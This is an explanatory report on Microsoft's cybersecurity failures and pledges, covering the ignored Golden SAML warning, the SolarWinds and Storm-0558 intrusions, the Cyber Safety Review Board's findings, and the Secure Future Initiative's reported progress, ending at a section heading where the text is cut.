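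| Reason for refusing | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| An attacker must already control a server on the customer's premises, so the flaw crosses no security boundary | True, but the forged token extends a local break-in to the cloud, which Microsoft was selling as the safer place for data |
| A public warning would alert attackers | Reasonable at first, but much weaker once outsiders had published the method |
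| Federal employees must log in with smart cards, which would no longer work for cloud services | A serious obstacle for federal agencies, though not for most other customers |
| Microsoft was planning a product to replace AD FS | It had no release date, and customers did not get it until 2022 |
| The change could upset the federal government and cost Microsoft a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions | A commercial reason only |
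| A second login would remove an advantage over Okta, a rival whose users had to log in twice | A commercial reason only |

Harris recalled a product manager telling him that the refusal was "a business decision, not a technical one". The smart-card problem is Microsoft's best argument, because a security measure that locks civil servants out of their work does real harm. But it does not explain why the company kept the weakness from everybody else. Harris privately told the New York Police Department, a large customer, about the weakness, and its technology staff decided to switch the feature off and accept the extra login.

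In November 2017 the security firm CyberArk published the same technique under the name "Golden SAML" and included a demonstration, which attackers could adapt. Microsoft's researchers reviewed it and decided to work on other things. In 2018 Harris and a colleague realised that a forged token also gets around multifactor authentication, the extra step, such as a code sent by text message, that many organisations add to a password. The response centre still would not act. In March 2019, after notifying Microsoft, two researchers from the security company Mandiant demonstrated the attack at a German conference and released their tools. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020 and says he raised the matter one last time in his exit interview with the vice-president responsible for Azure's cloud security.

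Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security products. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, made the same criticism to the Senate in 2021, saying that attackers had taken advantage of limits in the design of Microsoft's login system, according to CRN's *10 Boldest Statements From The SolarWinds Senate Hearing*. But Harris's new job cannot explain warnings he gave while he worked for Microsoft. A police official confirmed the New York meeting, Harris posted a guarded warning about AD FS on LinkedIn in 2019, and three former colleagues remembered his complaints about the product team. The product manager's remarks about contracts and competitors are the least certain part of the account, because ProPublica had only Harris's memory of them and the managers he named did not return its calls.

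Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It replied that its assessment of the issue had "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". CyberArk's experience partly supports this. Before publishing, the firm described the technique to a private group of about ten security researchers from several companies, and most of them asked what the fuss was about. The response centre's judgement was therefore ordinary for its time. But the consensus was about how serious the technique was, and Harris says the product managers agreed with him on that and refused for other reasons.

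If Harris's account is right, managers knowingly left a serious hole in a login system open, partly to protect sales. That would be the clearest kind of breach of the 2002 promise. The people involved ranked as high as corporate vice-president. Nothing in the account shows that Nadella knew of the warning, although Harris and other former employees say he had made clear inside the company that Microsoft needed a share of the Pentagon contract.

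### The SolarWinds campaign and Brad Smith's testimony

In December 2020, four months after Harris left, the security firm FireEye revealed that spies had broken into its network. US officials blamed Russia. The attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds, which later faced a court case over its security claims. Nearly 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the attackers then broke into about 100 companies and at least nine federal agencies, according to *Weathering the Storm* (2021), the record of a joint committee hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives.

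The attackers entered networks through Orion and by other routes. Once inside, they looked for a way to reach the victim's cloud data, and in some cases they copied the AD FS key and forged tokens, as Harris had predicted. ProPublica reports that they used the weakness against the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the National Institutes of Health. They also used it to read dozens of e-mail accounts at the Treasury. Microsoft soon advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on in AD FS, the step that Harris had proposed three years earlier. The reversal shows that the stopgap was workable, but it does not prove that the first decision was unreasonable, because an attack in progress justifies more inconvenience than a theoretical one.

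Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 23 February 2021. According to ProPublica, he assured Congress that the attackers had exploited "no vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service". In his written statement, *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Smith, 2021), he similarly contrasted the campaign with attacks that exploit software flaws, writing that it depended on stealing the passwords, keys and tokens inside customers' own networks.

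Whether Smith's assurance was true depends on what counts as a vulnerability. AD FS worked as its designers intended, so under a narrow definition there was nothing to exploit. But a vulnerability ordinarily means a flaw that an attacker could use, and the design Harris described plainly qualifies. A senator without technical training would probably have taken Smith to mean that Microsoft's products had played no part, which was wrong.

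Smith also told the senators that attackers had forged SAML tokens in only 15% of the cases Microsoft had found, or about nine of the 60 customers it had notified by then. He acknowledged that there were certainly other victims, since Microsoft could see an attack only once it reached Microsoft's cloud.

Senator Marco Rubio asked what Microsoft had done about forged credentials since learning of the problem. The transcript of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) records Smith's answer. He said that SAML was an industry standard dating from 2007, that Microsoft and others had long been moving people to a newer one, and that customers should take five precautions:

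- move their login service to the cloud
- secure all their devices, for which he mentioned Microsoft's Intune
- use multifactor authentication
- give each user only the access they need
- run a modern antivirus program such as Microsoft's Defender

Smith said that an organisation that had done all five would in all likelihood have suffered almost no damage. Much of this advice was good, because the attackers needed extensive control of a network before they could forge anything, and Microsoft had found that most of the federal agencies it notified lacked basic protections. Microsoft (2021) also reported that its own layers of defence had stopped the attackers from using SAML techniques against its corporate network, although they got in and viewed some source code. But Rubio had asked what Microsoft did after it knew, and no senator pursued the point when the reply was mostly about what customers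 should do.

One of Smith's statements is harder to defend. He said in written testimony that Microsoft's security staff learned of Golden SAML at "precisely the same time" as the government and the rest of the industry, from a public paper in 2017. Harris says he had already reported the weakness internally, and CyberArk's researchers, who have no stake in his dispute, say they contacted Microsoft staff before publishing. When a congressman asked Smith about the discrepancy at a House hearing in June 2024, he replied that he had not yet read that morning's ProPublica story, the outlet reported. ProPublica had sent Microsoft detailed questions nearly two weeks earlier. Smith may not have known in 2021 what Harris had told others in a very large company, and no evidence shows that he did. Even so, Congress received an inaccurate account of when Microsoft learned of the weakness, and it took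 a former employee to expose the error.

Microsoft is not the only one to blame for ignoring the published warnings. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, noted that researchers had described forged SAML tokens in 2017 and that the government and the private sector were still "caught flat footed". A Microsoft lobbyist told Senator Ron Wyden in February 2021 that the technique "had never been used in an actual attack" and that intelligence agencies had not treated it as a priority, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. This is a fair defence against the charge of recklessness, but a poor one for a company that had promised to deal with risks before they reached its customers.

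The refusal did little harm to Microsoft's business. The company won part of the Pentagon's cloud business, alongside Amazon, Google and Oracle, and its share price more than doubled between December 2020 and June 2024. It also developed an efficient way to detect the after-effects of forged tokens, but offered it only as part of Sentinel, which customers paid for separately.

### The White House spending pledges of August 2021

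Six months after the hearings, on 25 August 2021, President Joe Biden met technology executives to discuss the country's defences. The White House's *Biden Administration and Private Sector Leaders Announce Ambitious Initiatives* (2021) lists what the companies promised:

| Company | Promise | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $20 billion to build security into its designs and deliver "advanced security solutions" | Five years |
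| Microsoft | $150 million in technical services to help federal, state and local governments improve their security | Available immediately |
| Google | $10 billion for zero-trust programmes, the software supply chain and open-source security | Five years |
| IBM | Cybersecurity training for 150,000 people | Three years |
| Amazon | Free security training for the public, and a free multifactor login device for cloud account holders | None given |
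| Apple | A programme to improve security among its suppliers, including more than 9,000 in the United States | None given |

Microsoft pledged the most, an average of $4 billion a year, or about 2.4% of its $168 billion revenue in the financial year that had just ended. Nadella confirmed the figure in LinkedIn and Twitter posts, which *After Biden Meeting, Microsoft Commits $20 Billion for Cybersecurity* (Mackie, 2021) called low-key.

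The two largest promises, from Microsoft and Google, were the hardest to check. The White House list does not give either company's existing security budget, so a reader cannot tell how much of the money was new. It does not define security spending, and Microsoft's "advanced security solutions" could include products that it sells at a profit. The list also included no reporting requirement, so the two companies could decide whether and how to account for the money when the five years ended in August 2026. Even an audited total would not show whether customers were safer. Amazon made a much smaller promise, but any account holder could test it by asking for the device.

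More money would not have settled the dispute over AD FS, either. Microsoft could have published Harris's stopgap for almost nothing, but doing so would have made logging in less convenient and might have lost the company a contract. A spending pledge does not commit a company to accept such consequences. In the same year that Microsoft promised the $20 billion, it had a major cloud outage linked to its manual process for replacing the signing keys for consumer accounts, and it then stopped replacing them.

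## The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion and the government review

In May 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government was using a copy of a Microsoft signing key to read the e-mail of American officials who dealt with China. The key dated from 2016 and was one of the consumer signing keys that Microsoft had stopped replacing in 2021. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had got into Exchange Online, the cloud version of Microsoft's e-mail server. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the intrusion for the US government.

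The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China R. Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

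The number of victims was small, but Microsoft's defences did little to limit it. The stolen key, together with a flaw in Microsoft's login checks, could give the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account. Microsoft believes they targeted few accounts to lower the risk of detection.

### How the hackers got in

Microsoft runs two login systems. The one for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, is more than 20 years old, and the one for businesses and governments, now called Entra, came later. Each has its own signing keys, and a consumer key should open only consumer mail. The Board's account of the attack comes down to five steps:

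1. The hackers obtained the 2016 consumer key. Microsoft does not know how or when.
2. Using their own software, they made tokens for the people whose mail they wanted and signed them with the key.
3. They presented the tokens to the web version of Outlook, which found the signatures valid.
4. Outlook should then have refused a consumer key for a business account, but it never checked which kind of key had signed the token.
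5. The hackers read and downloaded the mail, sometimes from servers near the victim so that the traffic looked normal.

The missing check in the fourth step originated in a change Microsoft made in 2018. Some customers wanted programs that worked with both kinds of account, so the company started publishing details of both sets of keys at a single address. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company's documentation told developers to check the type of key, but the ready-made code it gave them checked only the signature. When the e-mail team moved to the shared address in 2022, its developers assumed that the code performed all the necessary checks. Microsoft's own development routine includes threat modelling, which is meant to catch this sort of misunderstanding.

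The theft of the key is still unexplained. Microsoft's best lead involves Affirmed Networks, a maker of 5G technology that it bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes the hackers had broken into an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. It then gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing the breach. Between April and August 2021, the hackers used that access to enter Microsoft's network, where they looked for documents about Azure and its login systems.

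Microsoft has no direct evidence that this earlier break-in led to the theft. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still working through them nine months later. It no longer had the logs that might have shown which one was correct. The Board could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

### The missed chances

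Several ordinary controls would have stopped the attack, limited it or exposed it sooner. Other large cloud providers already used such controls.

| Control | Microsoft in 2023 | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular replacement of keys | Staff had replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently, until they stopped in 2021 after a major outage | Google replaces keys automatically wherever it can |
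| Warning about old keys | No alert told staff that a key due for retirement in March 2021 still worked | Google's automatic replacement does not rely on staff to remember |
| Detection of forged tokens | The login system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | Google checks tokens against a record of those it issued, where possible. Some providers put secret data in real tokens so that forgeries stand out |
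| Limits on what one key can open | One key covered all consumer accounts and, through the flaw, business accounts too | Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. On Amazon's cloud, each signature authorises a single action |

The decision to stop replacing keys is the most relevant to the 2002 pledge. Microsoft was choosing between security and keeping the service running. A short pause was defensible because an outage harms customers immediately, while an old key does no harm unless someone steals it. Managers could not use Gates's rule about features and security to make that choice, because he had asked for both reliable and secure services in his memo.

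But the pause lasted more than two years. Microsoft had already automated key replacement in its business login system and had not finished doing the same for consumers. It told the Board that unforeseen difficulties in strengthening the consumer system had delayed the old key's retirement. Those difficulties do not explain the lack of an alert, which would have taken far less to build than a new key system.

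In the failure Andrew Harris described, managers refused to act on a specific warning. The Board reported no such warning about the 2016 key, so its findings suggest neglect more than a deliberate sacrifice of security. An investigator can find a missing control after almost any break-in, and the Board conceded that any one of Microsoft's failings "might be understandable". It based its criticism on the number of failings and on the fact that the same hackers had pursued such keys for over a decade.

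### Big Yellow Taxi and the paid logs

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 and 16 June 2023, with the help of an alert that its security staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". Exchange Online's MailItemsAccessed log can record each time someone opens a message. The staff had worked out which programs normally opened the department's mailboxes, and the alert went off when something unusual did. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

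Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices, and it took ten days to find the forged tokens. By the end of June it had disabled the key and blocked the method, and it soon saw the hackers fall back on phishing.

The State Department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence called G5. The other victims, few if any of whom had that licence, struggled to learn what they had lost. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that hackers had accessed the department's email. Microsoft also turned on the fuller logging, but it could not supply the earlier records because it did not collect them for customers without the licence. It first dated the Commerce break-in to 21 June, but logs it provided later showed that the break-in began on 6 June.

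Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had a similar problem. Without the premium logs, it could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft had initially suggested, wrongly, that the hackers were stealing tokens from them.

Some victims were slow to learn of the intrusion. Microsoft sent warnings by e-mail and text message, but several people took them for spam. Congressman Bacon received an e-mail telling him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent. He changed the password without using the link in the e-mail, and learned of the intrusion when the FBI contacted him a month later.

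Charging for logs was the kind of product decision that tests a security-first pledge. Exchange Online was not secure by default, because customers had to pay extra for the logs that could reveal a break-in, including one caused by Microsoft's own mistakes. Microsoft changed the policy in July 2023, within weeks of the State Department's call. Its post *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* presented the change as the result of "thoughtful conversations" with customers and authorities such as CISA. According to Neowin's *Microsoft will give its enterprise customers access to more cloud security logs*, standard customers would get detailed logs of e-mail access and more than 30 other types of record that had been premium features.

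Microsoft began the rollout that September. In 2024 CISA announced that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit service would get the wider logs, regardless of its licence. Microsoft also doubled the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days, but customers who wanted a full year of records still had to buy the premium version (Redmondmag, *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities*, 2023).

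Free logs alone would probably not have exposed the hackers much earlier. Few organisations studied the e-mail log closely even if they had it, and the State Department's team drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. But with the logs, Commerce and the British victims could have established what the hackers took. Other providers also charged for detailed logs, and Microsoft gave up some revenue when it stopped. Its quick reversal suggests that the main obstacle to free logs had been commercial, and that Microsoft removed it only after a public embarrassment.

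### The uncorrected explanation

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. According to the post, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a "crash dump", a snapshot used to diagnose faults in a program. A software error let the key into the snapshot. Microsoft said staff then moved the snapshot from the isolated production network to the corporate network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account.

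Microsoft admitted in the post that it had no logs of the theft, and called this route "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the rest of the sequence as fact, said three times that it had corrected an issue along the way, and wrote that "Our technical investigation has concluded." Some news coverage, such as ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*, omitted the qualification.

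Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and it told the Board so in November 2023, the same month it announced its new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, but it left the post unchanged. Early in the review it had told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, which was then finishing its work.

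Microsoft made the correction grudgingly. It opened with its "continued commitment to transparency and trust" and a list of what had not changed before acknowledging that "we have not found a crash dump containing the impacted key material". It said its leading hypothesis was still that the key had escaped through an operational error and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, judged that the crash-dump theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible".

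The Board rejected the claim that the errors in Microsoft's September post were immaterial, and its reasoning is persuasive. If a company knows how an intruder got in, it can close that route. Customers who believed the post thought Microsoft had done so, and they weighed the risk of using its cloud accordingly. Microsoft had some grounds for waiting to correct the post, since the investigation was continuing, a hasty correction might also have been wrong, and neither the list of victims nor the advice to customers had changed.

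This episode is particularly damaging because Microsoft could so easily have been honest. It could have corrected the post in an afternoon, whereas replacing an old login system takes years and can cause outages. Microsoft was also the only party that knew the post was wrong until it told the Board.

### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

Microsoft disclosed a second serious break-in on 19 January 2024, while the Board was still at work. A group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read highly sensitive corporate e-mail accounts. The US government has identified the group as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. On 8 March, Microsoft added that the group had also entered some of its internal systems and source code repositories.

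In testimony to Congress that June, Brad Smith said the SVR's hackers used to withdraw once discovered, but over the previous six months had sent in more resources and fought for control of the computer. He also apologised for both the Chinese and the Russian intrusions. The written version of his testimony, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), says Microsoft expanded its security programme after the Russian attack.

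The Board cited the Russian intrusion as one of seven reasons for finding Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It is the weakest of the seven because the Board had no mandate to investigate that attack and did not explain which controls had failed. It is also weak evidence against the Secure Future Initiative, which was barely two months old when Microsoft disclosed the break-in. But it does show that the Chinese group's success was not an isolated case of bad luck, since a second foreign intelligence service had reached sensitive parts of Microsoft within a year.

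### The verdict and Microsoft's response

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Board's report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024). The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found that Microsoft had drifted from the ethos of Gates's memo and told the company to restore that ethos immediately as a top priority.

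The report contains 25 recommendations. These matter most for judging later promises:

- Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reforms, with dates, and hold leaders at all levels accountable for it.
- Microsoft should consider giving new features a lower priority until it has made substantial security improvements.
- Cloud providers should include security logs in their basic service.
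- They should replace keys automatically and often, and be able to recognise tokens they did not issue.
- They should promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.
- They should publish all vulnerabilities in their services through the CVE catalogue, even those that customers need not patch.
- CISA should check every year which of the recommended practices the major providers follow, publish the results, and name any company that refuses to answer.

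The second recommendation amounted to a cautious version of the 2002 development halt. The last was the most important for outsiders, because it would have replaced a single investigation with regular public checks. Microsoft was not required to follow any of the recommendations.

Smith told the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 June 2024 that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report, "without equivocation or hesitation". By his count, 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft, four addressed to it by name and 12 to all cloud providers. He said the company was acting on all 16. It had begun moving both login systems to a new key store based on tamper-resistant hardware, and was adding secret data to its tokens to detect forgeries. Smith also said Microsoft had invited CISA to its headquarters for a detailed technical briefing.

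This was a marked change from February 2021, when he had answered a senator's question about Microsoft's conduct largely with advice for customers. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reported that at the 2024 hearing he also promised to give Congress timelines and benchmarks for the 16 recommendations, a promise specific enough for the committee to check. But accepting blame once a report is finished is easier than publishing bad news unprompted, which Microsoft had just spent months failing to do.

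### The Board as a judge

President Joe Biden created the Board by executive order in 2021, modeling it loosely on the body that investigates American plane crashes. Eight federal officials and four people from outside government took part in the Microsoft review. The outside members kept their regular jobs, many of them in the technology industry, so the Board could easily end up investigating a member's competitor.

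Smith said at the 2024 hearing that it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review, and worried that others would use the Board to "make hay out of others' mistakes". A member of the committee replied that any such people had stepped aside. The most prominent of them was Heather Adkins, the Board's deputy chair and a security executive at Google. Robert Silvers, who chaired the Board, told Lawfare that she had recused herself because of her employer, and that all members had to declare their assets and sources of income to the Department of Homeland Security.

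Her replacement as deputy chair for the review was Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded Microsoft's competitor CrowdStrike but by then chaired the Silverado Policy Accelerator. A past tie is weaker than a current job, but a cautious designer of the review would have avoided it in a case about Microsoft. Some companies had raised the general problem before the report appeared. The Washington Times (2024) described industry concerns that businesses with executives on the Board, such as Google and Palo Alto Networks, could gain an unfair advantage.

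Any bias is unlikely to have distorted the main facts. The Board learned from Microsoft that the company had stopped replacing keys, had no alert for old ones and knew its September post was wrong, and Microsoft had no reason to invent these admissions. Competitors could have had more influence on the comparison with other providers and the broad verdict on Microsoft's culture, which required judgement. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence because many of the report's footnotes cite private meetings or read only "Anonymized".

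The federal members had an interest of their own, because government departments had chosen Microsoft's cloud and most had not bought the logs that would have revealed the intrusion. The government's FedRAMP programme had also approved cloud services under rules that did not consistently require sound handling of keys. The Board recommended changes to FedRAMP, but in milder language than it used for Microsoft.

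The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to change this, and *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps* (Friedman, 2023) reported on a proposal to write the Board into law with subpoena power. The lack of this power did little visible damage in the Microsoft case. The Board thanked the company for its full cooperation, and a subpoena could not have produced logs that no longer existed. Lawyers' advice is normally protected from subpoenas, so Microsoft might still have declined to discuss its delay in correcting the post.

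In late 2024 the Board began its next investigation, into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Alperovitch said some of the companies told CISA they would not share details of the attack because the Board was part of CISA, Government Executive (2025) reported. He called the Board unsustainable in its existing form and said a new version needed subpoena power.

Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the executive order and later advised the Board's chair on the Microsoft review. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) agrees about the link to CISA, calling it "perhaps the biggest mistake we made when designing the board". He spent weeks assuring companies that CISA would not pass on what they told it while they were dealing with an attack, and was astonished that they were more comfortable confiding in law enforcement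 and intelligence agencies.

Greene also credits the Board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to take "dramatic, public action". He is not a neutral source, and Microsoft had announced its security programme five months before the report. Still, the company expanded the programme after the report and adopted the Board's recommendations as part of it. The Board also got Microsoft to correct the September post, which had stood for months even though outside researchers and CISA had criticised the company's public statements.

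### The Board since January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamin Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the Board. Cybersecurity Dive quoted his aim as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The Board's members were in the middle of the Salt Typhoon review, which they never completed.

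In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the Board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a review of the Board's structure first because he saw "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". The administration kept Biden's executive order in force, so it could appoint new members at any time, but the seats were still empty in November 2026.

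That month Microsoft's e-mail service failed worldwide for most of a day. The company blamed a hidden defect in a July update, a surge in traffic and having nearly 14% of its capacity already offline. Hanson (2026) notes in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that Microsoft wrote its own report on the failure. Microsoft said the outage was not a cyberattack. Even a fully staffed Board might not have reviewed it, because the Board could not choose its own cases and had never reviewed an accidental failure.

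Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 bill would create an independent board with subpoena power. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November. It has support from both parties but would put its investigators inside CISA, the arrangement that made telephone companies unwilling to talk. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

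## Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, 2023–2026

Microsoft made its second security-first pledge in two stages. On 2 November 2023, less than four months after disclosing the Exchange Online intrusion, it announced a company-wide security programme called the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). In an internal e-mail that Microsoft (2023) made public, its leaders told staff that the speed and sophistication of attacks called for a new approach to building software. They planned better handling of signing keys and safer default settings. They gave a clear figure only for cloud repairs, where they intended to halve the time Microsoft took to fix flaws.

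Microsoft made the pledge on 3 May 2024, a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings. Charlie Bell, the company's head of security, wrote in Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) that security now came before "all other features". Chief executive Satya Nadella sent staff a memo on the same theme. According to Ahmed, in *For Microsoft, it's now security first and everything else second*, he told employees that if security conflicted with another objective, they should "Do security." He added that this could mean holding back new features or ending support for older systems.

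Nadella's wording resembles Gates's but is slightly easier to test, because Nadella named things Microsoft might have to give up. Bell's post went further than the 2002 memo by listing 28 objectives in six groups, which Microsoft calls pillars. A "tenant", in the second row below, is one organisation's or team's separate area of Microsoft's cloud.

| Pillar | Objectives | Set at 100% | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
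| Identities and secrets | 7 | 4 | Protect every login token with stateful checks |
| Tenants and production systems | 6 | 4 | Give every user and program only the access it needs |
| Networks | 3 | 2 | Divide all production networks into isolated segments |
| Engineering systems | 5 | 4 | Keep an inventory of all software used to run products |
| Monitoring | 4 | 4 | Keep all security logs for at least two years |
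| Response | 3 | 0 | Fix serious cloud flaws faster |

None of the objectives had a deadline, although the Board had asked for a plan with dates. Microsoft had earlier promised to halve repair times but now promised only to reduce them. Most of the objectives concerned Microsoft's own systems. That made sense after two foreign intelligence services had broken into them, but the list largely left out the programs that customers run on their own machines.

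### Governance and executive pay

By September 2024, Microsoft had appointed deputy chief information security officers to oversee 13 areas of the company, including Azure, gaming and AI. According to Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024), the deputies form a council that reports to the chief information security officer, who reports to the senior leadership team and the board of directors. The leadership team would review SFI every week, and the board would receive an update every quarter.

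This gave security a regular place on the agenda of the people who control budgets, which it had lacked when Andrew Harris was trying to get a warning past product managers. But a deputy responsible for an engineering division reports into that division, the same conflict of interest Microsoft created when it broke up the Trustworthy Computing group in 2014. The meetings may also have stopped being weekly by April 2025, when THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) described the executive review as "biweekly", which probably means every two weeks.

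From July 2024, every employee's performance review also had to cover security. The change addressed a real problem, as former members of the response centre had complained that Microsoft promoted people for new features and never for repairs. Microsoft's main evidence that the change worked is that 99% of employees completed a training course and that engineers' attitudes to security improved by nine points in an internal survey. This evidence is weak because neither figure shows whether managers who shipped insecure products earned less.

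Microsoft's announcements said only that "part" of senior executives' pay would depend on security. In June 2024, Brad Smith told Congress that, starting that July, cybersecurity would decide one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's annual bonus.

That is a small amount by the standards of executive pay. Nadella stood to receive a cash bonus of about $10.7 million for the year to June 2024, in a package worth more than $80 million, most of it in shares. Even if the whole bonus had depended on individual performance, a third of it would have been about 4% of the package. The actual share was smaller because part of the bonus depended on financial results.

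The clearest case of security affecting pay came before this formula took effect. Nadella asked the board to cut his 2024 bonus to reflect his responsibility for security, and the directors paid him $5.2 million, about half of what he would have received. Few executives give up money after a breach, as he did, but his total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million. In the following financial year, the first under the formula, it reached about $96.5 million. A poor security record could therefore reduce an executive's pay, but by far less than a rising share price would increase it.

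### What the four progress reports show

Microsoft published progress reports in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The September 2024 report contains no overall score. The later scores come from Microsoft's April summary *Securing our future* (2025), its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

| Report | Reached target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Remaining objectives |
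|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None listed | 5 | 11 | 12 of 28 |
| November 2025 | None listed | 5 | 12 | 11 of 28 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

In its July 2026 summary, Microsoft did not say how many objectives there were in total or name the three it had finished. If there were still 28, it had finished about one in nine after more than two years, and ten were not yet labeled "significant progress". The pace looks slow, but many of the objectives involve replacing systems that thousands of other programs depend on, and a company that wanted good publicity could have declared more of them finished.

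The individual measures look better. The next table compares the headline figures that Microsoft published, and a dash means that its summary had no comparable figure. The November column also draws on Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* page, which lists progress on each objective.

| Objective | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect signing keys | Keys for both login systems in special hardware and replaced automatically | Consumer signing service on isolated machines | About 95% of business signing machines isolated | – |
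| Check tokens with standard code | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Use logins that resist phishing | Complete in production systems | 92% of employee accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
| Stop credentials working across boundaries | Controls on 110,000 certificates | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Remove unused apps | 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million in total |
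| List network devices | More than 99% | More than 99% | All production devices | – |
| Use standard build processes | 85% | – | Nearly all | – |
| Block unapproved software packages | – | – | About 89% | 83% of build pipelines |
| List production systems | – | 97% | More than 98% | – |
| Standardise security logs | Most services | – | 72% of services | – |
| Detect attacks automatically | – | 200 detections added | More than 250 in total | More than 350 in total |
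| Fix cloud flaws within the deadline | "Improvements", no figure | 73% | 72% | – |

The work on signing keys matters most because it addresses the failures that allowed the 2023 intrusion. By September 2024 Microsoft was automatically replacing the keys for both login systems, in its public and US government clouds, and storing them in hardware designed to resist theft. It had also added an alert that pages staff when anyone accesses the signing systems. These changes make a key harder to steal and give a thief less time to use it.

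The other important defence, stateful validation of identity tokens, has progressed less. Microsoft promised it for all tokens in May 2024. This kind of check lets Google recognise a token it never issued. Four months later, Microsoft's forgery detection was in "limited adoption". In November 2025 it reported "high coverage for critical tokens" without giving a percentage. Customers still have no figure for judging whether Microsoft would now catch a forged token, which it failed to do in 2023.

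Microsoft met its shortened deadlines for fixing cloud flaws 73% of the time in April 2025 and 72% in November. It said it had extended the programme to more products and less severe flaws, which could easily hide an improvement. Microsoft had originally promised to halve the time it took to fix flaws, but because it did not state the deadlines, these rates cannot show whether it kept that promise.

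Microsoft changed what it counted, which makes other comparisons difficult. The login figures cover employee accounts in one report, employees and devices in another, and pairs of users and devices in the latest. The figure for protection against unapproved packages fell from about 89% to 83%, but Microsoft based the earlier figure on progress in network isolation and the later one on a count of pipelines, the automated processes that turn source code into a finished program. Protection may have slipped, or Microsoft may have adopted a stricter measure.

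Nearly complete coverage can also leave a dangerous gap. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft's e-mail in late 2023 got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. If Microsoft's roughly 230,000 employees each used two devices, 99.97% coverage would leave about 140 user and device pairs unprotected. So removing forgotten accounts and apps may have done as much good as strengthening logins. Microsoft had deleted 6.3 million unused tenants by April 2025.

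### Changed targets and outside checks

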